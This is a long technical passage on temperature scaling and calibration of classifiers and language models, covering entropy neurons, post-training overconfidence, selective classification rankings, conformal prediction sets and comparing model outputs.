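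The method fails if the held-out set contains no errors. Every term of the loss then falls as β grows, so the fitted temperature is zero and every prediction becomes certain. Suppose 1,000 two-class examples all have a margin of 5. The best β is 0.92 with ten errors, 1.38 with one, and infinite with none. Mattei and Loureiro note that an infinite β is correct if the inputs fully determine the classes. More often the held-out set is too small, and the fit makes overconfidence worse. They suggest requiring β ≤ 1, so that the fitted model is never more confident than the original, or adding a little smoothing.

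They also state that one error is enough to guarantee a unique best β, but the right class's logit must also be above the mean logit on average. If a model does too badly on the held-out set to meet this condition, the loss rises from β = 0 onwards and no positive β is best.

Temperature scaling can correct a trained network's logits, even though training also minimises log loss, because the scale that suits the training images may not suit new ones. A network can rescale its own logits by changing the size of its final weights. Without weight decay, its average loss on the training set therefore equals its average entropy when it reaches a minimum of the training loss. Temperature scaling meets the same condition on the data used to fit it. If the network has memorised the training images, both averages are close to zero there, but on new images the loss is higher while the entropy stays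 low.

Mattei and Loureiro give overfitting as the classical explanation for overconfidence. They also point to theoretical results on logistic regression showing that calibration doesn't get steadily worse as models gain parameters, so a model's size alone doesn't explain its overconfidence.

Language models start with an advantage because they can't reach zero loss on a huge and varied corpus, where the next token is often uncertain however long training lasts. Mattei and Loureiro describe models fresh from pretraining, the initial stage of learning to predict text, as fairly well calibrated.

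### Inputs far from the training data

A temperature fitted on familiar inputs doesn't control the scale of the logits on unfamiliar ones. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved a version of this for ReLU networks, whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*.

With a fixed set of active units, a ReLU network is an affine function, meaning a matrix multiplication followed by adding a constant. The input space therefore divides into a finite number of regions, each with its own affine function. The regions are convex, so a straight line can enter each of them only once. Now take an input x and move outwards along the ray αx by increasing α. After finitely many crossings the ray enters a region that it never leaves, and from there on

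logits = α·(Vx) + a

where V and a are the matrix and constant of the last region. Every logit now changes linearly with α, and so does every gap between two logits. Unless two classes tie for the fastest growth, one class pulls ahead of all the others and its probability tends to 1.

For example, let the logits in the last region be (0.2α, 0.1α + 1, 0). At α = 10 they are (2, 2, 0), and the first two classes tie. The probability of the first class is 0.72 at α = 20, 0.98 at α = 50, and 0.9999 at α = 100. The input has only moved further away, without becoming more like the first class in any meaningful sense. For large α, distance has the same effect as an inverse temperature, and if all logits are divided by a fixed T, the model still reaches the same confidence at a larger α.

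The theorem describes what happens as inputs move arbitrarily far away, but pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues still found high confidence on noise images within the normal pixel range. They reduced this confidence by also training the network to give nearly uniform predictions on noise.

Pearce and colleagues offered a partial reply. They noted that softmax confidence detects unfamiliar images moderately well, which the theorem alone would not lead one to expect, and gave two reasons. Trained networks place the boundaries between classes so that the features of unfamiliar images more often fall where confidence is lower. The layers also respond most strongly to patterns that were common in training, so unfamiliar images tend to produce weaker features. In their experiments, extrapolation of the kind Hein and colleagues described caused fewer failures than overlap, where unfamiliar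 images had nearly the same final-layer features as familiar ones. They did not dispute the theorem, but showed that the inputs people usually test are rarely far out along a ray in the space of final-layer features, and that a network can be confidently wrong for other reasons.

### The final normalisation layer of a language model

Most language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running vector for each token. A final normalisation layer rescales this vector before the output weight matrix turns it into logits. The common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain and bias. The division gives the vector almost the same length every time, so the logits can't grow without limit as those of a ReLU classifier can.

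In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed layer normalisation from GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. They replaced division by each vector's own standard deviation with division by a fixed average, one layer at a time, while training the models a little further. On most text the log loss rose only slightly, but the models became overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium the average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, and the expected calibration error rose from about 0.019 to 0.034.

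The largest model, GPT-2 XL, had an average loss of 130.2 on one text collection, compared with 2.44 for the original model. Three of the 10,000 samples caused the high average. They contained formatting characters missing from the text used for the extra training, and some individual tokens in them had losses of more than a million nats. Such losses require equally large logit gaps, which the original model's normalisation prevents.

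Normalisation also lets the model change the scale of its logits from one token to the next. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies entropy neurons, which are units in the last layer that strongly affect entropy but have little effect on which token is most likely. Their output weights are large even though weight decay penalises large weights. Their direct effect is to add nearly the same amount to every logit, and softmax removes such a shift.

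In GPT-2 Small, the output matrix turns a vector of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues ranked the 768 directions by how strongly the matrix amplifies them and found that the amplification drops sharply to almost zero at around the 755th. They call the remaining dozen or so directions an effective null space, because a vector in those directions barely changes any logit. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions, but they still make the running vector longer, so the normalisation layer divides the whole vector by a larger number.

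Suppose the part of the vector that affects the logits has length 3, and a neuron adds a perpendicular part of length 4 in directions that don't affect them. The total length becomes 5, so the normalisation layer divides by 5 instead of 3 and the logits shrink to 0.6 times their former size. The logits (2, 1, 0) become (1.2, 0.6, 0), and the entropy rises from 0.832 to 0.989 nats. This is the same as applying a temperature of 1.67 to that one token. The equivalence is exact only if the layer adds no bias after dividing, which is true of Meta's Llama models but not of GPT-2.

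To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron's output at its average value and measured the change in loss on 25,600 tokens, then repeated this with the normalisation layer's divisor held at its original value. Holding the divisor hardly affected the result for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made the change in loss much smaller for six entropy neurons, in some cases removing most of it. They found similar neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2.

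One neuron in GPT-2 Small raised the entropy of the model's predictions especially strongly on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100 tokens of ordinary text, so that the second half was easy to predict. When they kept the neuron from rising above its average activation in the first half, the entropy in the second half fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increased the loss when the model's prediction was right and prevented large losses when the model was confidently wrong.

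Baroni and colleagues measured the effect over general text. In GPT-2 Medium, fixing the three strongest entropy neurons at their averages lowered the entropy by more than 3% but changed the log loss by only 0.1%. Neither changed in the version without normalisation, as the proposed mechanism predicts. In GPT-2 XL, however, removing the top three neurons raised the entropy. These neurons also account for only part of the overconfidence of the models without normalisation. Disabling three of them in an ordinary fine-tuned GPT-2 Small gave the same entropy as the version without normalisation, but the loss still differed by about 0.06 nats, or 2%.

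The neurons are not pure temperature controls either. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models false statements such as "Paris is the capital of Italy" and asked them to complete the same sentence. The models always chose the most likely token, so a change of temperature alone could not have altered their answers. Disabling 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, still changed some of them. Of the answers that had followed neither the false statement nor the model's stored knowledge, 2.5% switched to the false statement, compared with 0.3% when the researchers disabled random neurons. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2% switched when entropy neurons were disabled. Answers that had followed the statement or the stored knowledge stayed the same 99.5% of the time in Phi-1.5, so the neurons' effect is close to that of a temperature change.

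Part of the reason may be that the ignored directions still have some effect on the prediction. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) found that the weakest directions of the output matrix account for a large share of the difference between the leading candidates. Their disproportionate effect fades as a higher temperature makes the prediction more even.

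Models can also change their confidence without changing the scale of their logits. Stolfo and colleagues found other neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. In Pythia 410M, high-entropy predictions tended to be closer to overall token frequencies. A change in entropy from one token to the next can therefore come from the normalisation layer, a move towards common tokens, or new evidence about what comes next.

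### Large margins after post-training

Post-training often makes language models much more confident. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models on multiple-choice questions, using the probabilities of the answer letters as confidence. Many instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral did the same, while the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models they tested spread probability more evenly. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this variation, but they had no access to the companies' training methods and present the explanation as a hypothesis.

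*TASR* (2026) studied question answering in which a system searches for documents in several rounds and decides after each one whether to stop. With a Qwen model, the logit margin between the top two tokens ranged from about 0 to 14.9 nats, and the upper end corresponds to odds of about 3 million to 1. When asked to state its confidence, the model gave the rating 5 in 96.5% of cases, and those answers had a calibrated probability of only about 0.57. The margin was more informative, differing by 2.75 nats between the two outcomes the system had to tell apart, against 0.07 for the stated rating. Margins gave useful probabilities only after they were mapped to observed results, since odds of millions to 1 are not believable.

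*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) found the same saturation in Llama-70B and GPT-4o mini, where 65 to 94% of the confidence scores from token probabilities were above 0.99. With two classes, a score above 0.99 requires a logit margin above 4.6. The fitted temperatures were between 1.9 and 6.8, so the logits were about two to seven times too large.

Temperature scaling can help a model whose scores all look like 1, because those scores can still have different margins. Müller and colleagues argue that it can't help a fully collapsed model, since the scores no longer carry any information to recover. That is true if the scores are identical, or if rounding has made them so. In the GPT-4o mini tests, scores stored to four decimals allowed the model to handle only 0 to 5% of cases within a 5% error limit. Applying the fitted temperature before rounding raised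 this to between 63 and 75%, so the logits still held much of the information that was lost when the scores were rounded.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can produce large margins in much the same way that training on separable data makes logits grow. It trains a model on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. The loss depends on Δ, the change in the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) points out that the gradient with respect to Δ is not zero at any finite value, so training can keep increasing the margin. It argues that the effect is worst for obscure facts, because a model that hasn't learned the answer starts with nearly equal logits for the candidates, and training then creates a margin that reflects no knowledge.

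The widening also continues for longer than under ordinary log loss, because DPO multiplies Δ by a constant, often 0.1, before applying the loss. With a constant of 0.1, the gradient at Δ = 10 is still 54% of its size at Δ = 0, compared with less than 0.01% for a two-class classifier trained with log loss at a margin of 10. This argument applies to training that runs forever, but real runs stop early. Pairs with conflicting preferences would also put the minimum of the loss at a finite Δ.

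*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that the reward models used in reinforcement learning often give confident responses higher scores, whether or not those responses are correct.

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to act like a change of temperature, though. Suppose a model chooses one token from a distribution p_0, each token has a known reward r, and training maximises the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the new distribution to p_0. This is the earlier problem of balancing average score against entropy, with r + λ log p_0 as the score and λ as the temperature. The solution is softmax(log p_0 + r/λ), so training adds r/λ to each logit. With logits (2, 1, 0), a reward of 1 for the second token only, and λ = 0.5, the new logits are (2, 3, 0). The entropy falls from 0.832 to 0.714 nats, but changing the temperature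 could not have produced this distribution, because the top token is different. Without the KL penalty, all the probability moves to the token with the highest reward.

*Steepest Paths First* (2026) tested how much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes only from sharpening. With a calibrated temperature on held-out problems, the trained model kept 92% of its gain in sampled answers at training step 10 and 97 to 100% from step 20 onwards, so most of the gain came from moving probability between answers. When the model was trained without a KL penalty, its logits also spread out late in training, which suggests mild sharpening.

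The evidence on calibration is more mixed. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, a method that rewards sampled answers relative to one another. After training, the model gave its own responses higher probabilities, and the gap between the probabilities of its correct and incorrect responses narrowed. Saturation alone could cause that narrowing, because probabilities that are all near 1 cannot differ much.

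*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* extends the condition for an optimal temperature to whole passages by comparing the entropy of models' own text with their log loss on human text. Instruction tuning moved the two further apart in Llama 3 but closer together in the other model families, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. The researchers suspect that the Llama 3 result comes from a problem with its tokeniser settings, which control how the software splits text into tokens.

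## Ranking one model's predictions by uncertainty

People often use uncertainty only to rank a single model's predictions, for example to accept the most confident ones and pass the rest to a specialist. This requires the right order but not accurate probabilities. Applying one temperature to every input preserves the order when there are two classes, but with more than two it can reverse which of two inputs looks more certain.

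### A reversal with 1,000 classes

Take a classifier with 1,000 classes and two inputs. On input A, one rival class has a logit 1 below the top logit, and the other 998 are 20 below it. On input B, all 999 rivals are 5 below the top. Dividing the softmax fraction by the top class's term gives

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−g_j/T))

where g_j is the gap between the top logit and the logit of rival j, and the sum runs over the rivals. At T = 1 the sum is 0.37 for A and 6.73 for B.

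| T | Confidence, A | Confidence, B | Entropy, A (nats) | Entropy, B (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.129 | 0.582 | 6.399 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.957 | 0.365 | 0.478 |
| 0.4 | 0.924 | 0.996 | 0.269 | 0.050 |

At T = 1, A looks far more certain than B, whose rivals are each improbable but together hold 87% of the probability. Lowering the temperature shrinks every rival's term, and B's shrink faster because its nearest rivals are further below the top logit. The ranking by confidence reverses at a temperature of about 0.58, and the ranking by entropy at about 0.48. At T = 0.5, B therefore has higher confidence, but A still has lower entropy.

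The reversal follows from the earlier approximations. At high temperatures, confidence increases with the gap between the top logit and the mean logit, which is about 20 for A and 5 for B. At low temperatures, it increases with the logit margin, which is 1 for A and 5 for B. Changing the temperature can reverse the order of two inputs when the one with the larger gap has the smaller margin.

With two classes, the only gap between logits is the margin m, and confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−m/T)) at temperature T. At every temperature, confidence rises and entropy falls as m grows, so both measures rank inputs by margin.

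A common temperature divides every logit margin by the same number, so it never changes the ranking by margin, however many classes there are. This ranking avoids the reversal because the margin depends only on the two largest logits.

### When plain confidence is the best score

A ranking can be the same at every temperature and still be wrong. Suppose the probabilities at T = 1 are exact, so the top class is correct for 73% of inputs like A and 13% of inputs like B. Sorting by margin would accept the B inputs first, even though the top class is wrong for 87% of them. If the probabilities at T = 0.5 are exact instead, the B inputs should come first.

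C. K. Chow proved the general result in 1970. If the softmax probabilities equal the true probabilities of the classes given the input, ranking predictions by confidence gives the fewest expected errors, whatever share of inputs is accepted. Each prediction's confidence is then its chance of being correct, so if a rule accepts one input and rejects another with higher confidence, swapping the two raises the expected number of correct answers without changing the number accepted. If passing a case to a specialist is a fraction d as bad as making an error, the best policy is to answer whenever the confidence is at least 1 − d.

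Predictions can be ranked without exact probabilities, since any increasing function of the chance of being correct gives the same order. Calibration alone does not guarantee a useful ranking. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.8 on every input is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help in choosing which inputs to accept.

### A test on 84 image classifiers

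Cattelan and Silva tested how well confidence and its alternatives rank real predictions. They used 84 published classifiers trained on ImageNet, with 5,000 validation images for tuning and the other 45,000 for evaluation, and repeated each experiment on ten random splits.

Their measure starts from the risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of inputs the model answers, and risk is the error rate on those answers. Lowering the acceptance threshold moves along the curve from low to full coverage, and the area under it is the average risk. A less accurate model has a larger area even with a perfect ranking, so Cattelan and Silva normalise the area:

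normalised area = (area − area of a perfect ranking) / (error rate − area of a perfect ranking)

A perfect ranking puts every correct answer ahead of every error and scores 0. A random ranking scores 1 on average. Suppose one of four predictions is wrong. If the error comes last, the risks at the four coverage levels are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, which average 0.0625. If it comes third, they are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.146. The error rate is 0.25, so the normalised area for this ranking is (0.146 − 0.0625)/(0.25 − 0.0625), or 0.44. A ranking that puts the error first scores 2.44.

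Some accurate classifiers did badly on this measure. EfficientNet-V2-XL classifies 85.6% of the images correctly, but keeping only its most confident predictions never brought the error rate below 5%, however few were kept. At low coverage, keeping fewer predictions even raised the error rate.

Cattelan and Silva compared two ways of choosing the temperature. One minimises log loss, as is usual for calibration. The other tries values from 0.01 to 3 and keeps the one with the smallest area under the risk-coverage curve. They also divided each input's centred logits by a norm of those logits. The table gives normalised areas, so lower is better.

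| Classifier and score | Original logits | T fitted to log loss | T fitted to ranking | Divided by norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-XL, confidence | 0.440 | 0.351 | 0.196 | 0.173 |
| EfficientNet-V2-XL, entropy | 0.597 | 0.430 | 0.194 | 0.172 |
| EfficientNet-V2-XL, logit margin | 0.194 | same | same | 0.173 |
| EfficientNet-V2-XL, maximum logit | 0.768 | same | same | 0.169 |
| VGG16, confidence | 0.184 | 0.185 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
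| VGG16, entropy | 0.197 | 0.206 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| VGG16, logit margin | 0.205 | same | same | 0.205 |
| VGG16, maximum logit | 0.338 | same | same | 0.202 |

For EfficientNet-V2-XL, changing the temperature cut the normalised area for confidence by more than half. The logit margin did about as well without any tuning, because confidence ranks inputs by margin as the temperature approaches zero. The best score was the largest centred logit divided by the norm. With this score, the classifier answered 55.3% of the images at a 2% error rate.

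On VGG16, an older and less accurate network, no method noticeably beat plain confidence, and the margin did worse. Chow's rule implies this result for a network whose probabilities are close to exact. Cattelan and Silva suggest that a network trained to minimise log loss will usually have learned any simple rescaling that helps.

Of the 84 classifiers in the collection, 58 improved by more than 0.01, and plain confidence was already the best score for the other 26. The average gain was 0.037 with the temperature fitted to log loss, 0.055 with the untuned margin, 0.058 with the temperature fitted to ranking, and 0.069 with the norm-divided maximum logit. These averages count any loss, or any gain below 0.01, as zero, on the assumption that a user would check held-out images and keep plain confidence if nothing beat it. They therefore overstate the gain from switching to the margin without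 checking.

### Why dividing by the norm helps

The norm-divided score has the form

score = (z_1 − z̄) / (|z_1 − z̄|^p + … + |z_K − z̄|^p)^(1/p)

where z_1 is the top logit, z̄ is the mean logit and p is a number chosen on held-out images. The division acts as a separate temperature for each input, so it can reorder inputs that a single temperature leaves in place, including their margins.

The gain depends strongly on p, averaging 0.015 for the Euclidean norm (p = 2) and 0.068 for p = 5. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, most centred logits are close to zero, and raising them to the fifth power makes them negligible, so the score compares the top logit with the few others that are large. With p = 5, input A scores 0.892 because its rival's centred logit is almost as large as the top one, and input B scores almost exactly 1.

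Confidence gives the many unlikely classes more influence than the temperature-fitted and norm-divided scores do. For EfficientNet-B3, Cattelan and Silva added up the softmax terms of all classes ranked 100th or lower and divided the total by the runner-up's term. The ratio was 2.02 for confidence, 0.005 at the temperature fitted to ranking, and 0.024 for the norm-divided score.

The method also needs little data, since p is its only setting and trying whole numbers from 0 to 10 is enough. With 500 tuning images, fewer than one per class, its average gain was 0.067, compared with 0.052 for a temperature tuned for ranking. Centring the logits added almost nothing for most networks because their mean logits were already near zero. It helped noticeably in the few networks with a large mean, which would otherwise have distorted the score.

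The gains also held on corrupted images. Moderate corruption lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.8% to 58.9%. By rejecting uncertain images, the model could regain 80.8% accuracy on the rest while answering 52.3% of all images with plain confidence and 58.6% with the norm-divided score.

### Underconfident classifiers

Cattelan and Silva's results contradicted their expectation that dividing logits by their norm would improve the ranking by correcting overconfidence. They had expected a large norm to mark inputs on which the network was too confident and likely to be wrong, so that dividing by it would push those inputs down the ranking. But networks with many predictions above 0.999 confidence already ranked their predictions well, and the networks that improved most had more moderate confidences. The temperatures that gave the best ranking were generally below 1, which makes predictions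 more confident, whereas the usual remedy for overconfidence is a temperature above 1.

They suspect label smoothing and mixup, two training techniques that soften the labels. Mixup does this by blending pairs of training images along with their labels. They did not test this suspicion by retraining the networks.

Arithmetic makes the suspicion plausible. With 1,000 classes and targets that spread 10% of the probability evenly over them, a network that matches its targets puts 0.0001 on each wrong class, about 10% in total. Small differences between inputs in this tail's total probability can move confidence more than a strong competing class does. At T = 0.5, the same tail holds only about 0.001% of the probability, so a strong competing class has a clearer effect on confidence.

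Underconfidence worsens the ranking when the network gives too much probability to implausible classes, by amounts that vary from input to input. Underconfidence by itself can't explain a poor ranking, because halving every logit of a two-class model makes it less confident without changing the ranking.

This also explains why the best temperature for calibration can be a poor one for ranking. The expected calibration error, averaged over the 84 networks, was 0.131 for plain confidence, 0.030 with the temperature fitted to log loss, and 0.104 with the temperature fitted to ranking. Someone who needs both good probabilities and a good ranking can apply a separate temperature for each to the same logits.

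### Tests that found almost no effect

Other researchers have found that temperature scaling hardly changes a ranking. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares accuracy at each coverage level with that of a perfect ranking. For a model that is right 80% of the time, a perfect ranking gives 100% accuracy up to 80% coverage, and 0.8/0.9, or 88.9%, at 90% coverage. The average shortfall over all coverage levels is the numerator of Cattelan and Silva's normalised area.

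They trained a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, and ran similar tests on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of cars. Temperature scaling improved calibration throughout but left the shortfall largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall most. Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model, showed the same pattern on multiple-choice questions.

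They also give an example of a reversal with only three classes. At T = 1, the logits (−2, −3, −3) give a confidence of 0.576 and the logits (0, −0.1, −3) give 0.512. At T = 3, the confidences are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second input now has the higher confidence. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare, because any two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures and only if their logits match in a finely tuned way.

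The argument is weaker than the experiments. For two inputs to change places, their confidences only have to be equal at some temperature between T = 1 and the fitted temperature, not at the fitted temperature itself. This doesn't require fine tuning either, since moving from T = 1 to T = 0.5 reverses the order of A and B for any value of B's common gap between about 4.5 and 7.9. How many pairs swap depends on the network and has to be measured. Even when many pairs swap, the shortfall can stay the same, because swapping two correct answers doesn't change it.

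The two sets of results are compatible, given the temperatures and networks used. Rabanser and Papernot fitted the temperature for calibration. Cattelan and Silva found smaller gains from fitting the temperature to log loss than from fitting it to ranking, and on VGG16 the temperature fitted to log loss made the ranking by entropy slightly worse.

The networks also differed in how they were trained. Rabanser and Papernot trained theirs with ordinary cross-entropy loss, random crops and flips, while many of the 84 published classifiers used newer recipes. PyTorch's ResNet-18, which uses the older recipe, had a normalised area of 0.200, and the log-loss temperature changed it to 0.202. For the ResNet-50 that PyTorch retrained with label smoothing and mixup, the log-loss temperature reduced the area from 0.322 to 0.211, and the norm-divided score had an area of 0.168.

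Both studies include WideResNet-50, so the architecture can't explain the difference in their results. On CIFAR-100, after ordinary training, temperature scaling barely affected its ranking. In the published ImageNet version, a log-loss temperature reduced the normalised area from 0.359 to 0.229, and dividing by the norm reduced it to 0.167. The training recipe is the most likely cause, though ImageNet also has ten times as many classes, and so a longer tail. Training one network on one dataset with and without label smoothing would separate the effect of the recipe from that of the number of classes.

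A good temperature improves the ranking a lot when a network has a distorted tail, because it removes the distortion, but otherwise there is little for it to fix. Rescaling adds no new information about the input in either case, which is why Rabanser and Papernot recommend ensembles and scores that use the network's internal features. In one of their tests, they trained a small extra network to predict a ResNet-18's errors from its final-layer features. On CIFAR-100, the small network's advantage over the classifier's own error estimate, one minus the confidence, grew substantially during training, with and without temperature scaling. With the ensemble, the advantage stayed near zero.

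Some of the remaining shortfall comes from the questions. Gemma 3 4B had an average shortfall of 0.107 on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The shortfall was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter, where human and model answers agreed least.

### Prediction sets and temperature

Conformal prediction also uses the ranking, but it returns a set of classes for every input rather than abstaining on some, as selective classification does. A larger set indicates more uncertainty.

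The set contains every class whose score is no higher than a threshold. For the set to contain the right class with a probability of at least 1 − α, where α is the accepted error rate, the threshold has to be the kth smallest of the scores of the right classes on n held-out examples, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

The guarantee follows from counting. If the new input comes from the same source as the 99 examples, the score of its right class is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions when all 100 scores are ranked. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the 90th smallest held-out score. This is true whether or not the probabilities are accurate, so the guarantee holds at every temperature. But it is an average over inputs, and the sets can miss some classes much more often than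 others.

One condition is that the temperature must not depend on the examples that set the threshold. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz, 2025) describes the same problem for CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with written descriptions. Using the same labelled examples to adapt the classifier and set the threshold makes those examples look easier than new ones, so the prediction sets miss the right class too often. Fitting a single temperature should do less damage than refitting a classifier, but using separate examples avoids the problem.

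Dabah and Tirer used separate examples, and coverage stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the 90% target in every test, before and after temperature scaling. Set size depended on whether the score was LAC (based on the class's own probability), APS (based on the running total) or RAPS (APS plus a penalty for low-ranked classes). The table gives average set sizes before and after scaling. The last column gives the average distance from 90% coverage, in percentage points, for the 5% of classes where APS was furthest off.

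| Images and network | Fitted T | LAC | APS | RAPS | APS, worst classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 2.71 → 4.30 | 16.0 → 13.8 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 1.47 | 2.13 → 2.06 | 4.26 → 6.51 | 2.98 → 4.27 | 9.5 → 7.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 0.98 → 1.05 | 5.0 → 2.4 |

As in the earlier CIFAR-100 example, LAC hardly changed, while APS sets grew and covered the worst classes more evenly. RAPS behaved like APS. LAC's average set size can fall below 1, as on CIFAR-10, because LAC returns an empty set when no class is probable enough.

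The sets grow when the running totals of easy inputs fall by more than the threshold does, and the totals can fall a lot when there are many unlikely classes. Suppose an easy input's top logit is 10 higher than each of the other 999 logits. At T = 1 the top class has a probability of 0.957, so an APS threshold of 0.95 gives a set of one class. At T = 1.5 the top probability falls to 0.440, and each other class has about 0.0006. Even if the threshold falls to 0.90, the set needs 822 classes to reach it. Real models spread probability much less evenly over the unlikely classes, so their sets grow far less.

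Dabah and Tirer prove a limited version of the claim that easy inputs fall further. They show that when the temperature exceeds a certain bound, making a prediction's top class slightly more dominant makes the prediction's running total drop further. The result covers only small changes, so it supports the explanation but doesn't establish it for whole datasets.

On CIFAR-10 the effect was small because the networks were right about 95% of the time, so the top class alone nearly always met the 90% target. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2025) tests three pretrained networks on frames from drone videos of floods, fires and other events. Temperature scaling did not consistently make the prediction sets smaller there either.

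The counterpart of Chow's rule for prediction sets is that LAC gives the smallest average set size for a given coverage if the probabilities are exact. This doesn't make LAC's coverage more even across classes. In Dabah and Tirer's ImageNet test with ResNet-152, coverage for its worst classes was 23.1 percentage points from the target before scaling and 23.9 after.

Practice varies on whether to rescale the logits. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues describe temperature scaling as an optional step before computing the scores. CLIP's logits are cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1, already divided by a temperature learned in training. *LATA* (Bozorgtabar, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) applies the same three scores to medical image models and leaves the temperature at 1 by default.

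Dabah and Tirer varied the temperature from 0.3 to 2 for APS and RAPS. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, higher temperatures gave larger prediction sets and more even coverage across classes, and lower temperatures did the opposite. They recommend fitting one temperature for the probabilities that people read and choosing another for the sets by measuring set size and class coverage at several values on the calibration examples. The threshold must be recomputed whenever the second temperature changes, but it falls smoothly enough as the temperature rises that a simple curve through a few values can predict the rest.

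## Comparing distributions from different models

Two separately trained models can favor the same classes but have logits of very different scales. A distance between their output distributions therefore depends on both the pattern of each model's logits across classes and the scale of those logits.

### Distances between predictions

Suppose one model gives an input the logits (2, 1, 0) and another gives it (4, 2, 0). Both models rank the classes in the same order and place the second class's logit halfway between the other two. The KL divergence from the first prediction to the second is 0.160 nats. If the two models instead give (0.2, 0, 0) and (0, 0.2, 0), they prefer different classes, but the divergence is only 0.014 nats because both predictions are close to uniform. A search for disagreement based on KL divergence would therefore select the first pair, even though those models prefer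 the same class.

The divergence also grows with the scale that the models share. Multiplying both lists in the second pair by ten gives (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), which have a divergence of 1.361 nats, about a hundred times as much. For nearly uniform predictions, the KL divergence is about half the variance, under the uniform distribution, of the differences between the two lists of logits, so it rises with roughly the square of a common scale factor.

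Some people compare logits directly, using the squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. This also counts the shift. The lists (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) give the same prediction, but the squared distance between them is 300. In general,

squared distance = squared distance between the centred logits + K × (difference between the means)²

Centring both lists removes the second term but not the scale. One way to remove the scale as well is to divide each centred list by its standard deviation, which gives standardised logits, or Z-scores.

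| Pair of logits | KL divergence (nats) | Squared distance, raw | Centred | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) | 0 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0) | 0.160 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0, 0) and (0, 0.2, 0) | 0.014 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 9 |

Standardising reverses the order of the last two pairs. After standardising, the difference is zero between the models that differ only in scale and large between the models that prefer different classes. But standardising also magnifies small differences. If training noise produced the 0.2 in each list, the 9 in the last column is mostly noise.

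### Comparing models at their optimal temperatures

Standardising changes every prediction separately. A milder remedy is to fit one temperature per model on held-out examples and compare the models afterwards.

Fitting a temperature can change which of two models has the lower log loss. In the earlier example, the model gave all ten held-out examples the logits (4, 2, 0) and had a log loss of 1.143 at temperature 1. A second model that ignores its input and gives each of the three classes equal probability has a lower loss of 1.099, which is the same at every temperature. But at its optimal temperature of 2.4, the first model has a loss of only 0.901.

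*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) reports such reversals among real ensembling methods. For ensembles of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, averaging predictions over randomly altered copies of each test image made the log loss worse at T = 1 but better at the optimal temperature. On smaller image datasets, networks trained with Bayesian methods had looked better than ordinary ones, but after temperature scaling the ordinary networks matched them in most cases.

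They therefore proposed the calibrated log-likelihood, which is minus the log loss at the optimal temperature. To avoid giving up training data, they split the test set in half, fitted the temperature on each half to score the other, and averaged the results over five random splits. Across their models, the correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy rose from above 0.86 to above 0.95 with the calibrated version, so much of the disagreement between the two measures came from the scale of the logits.

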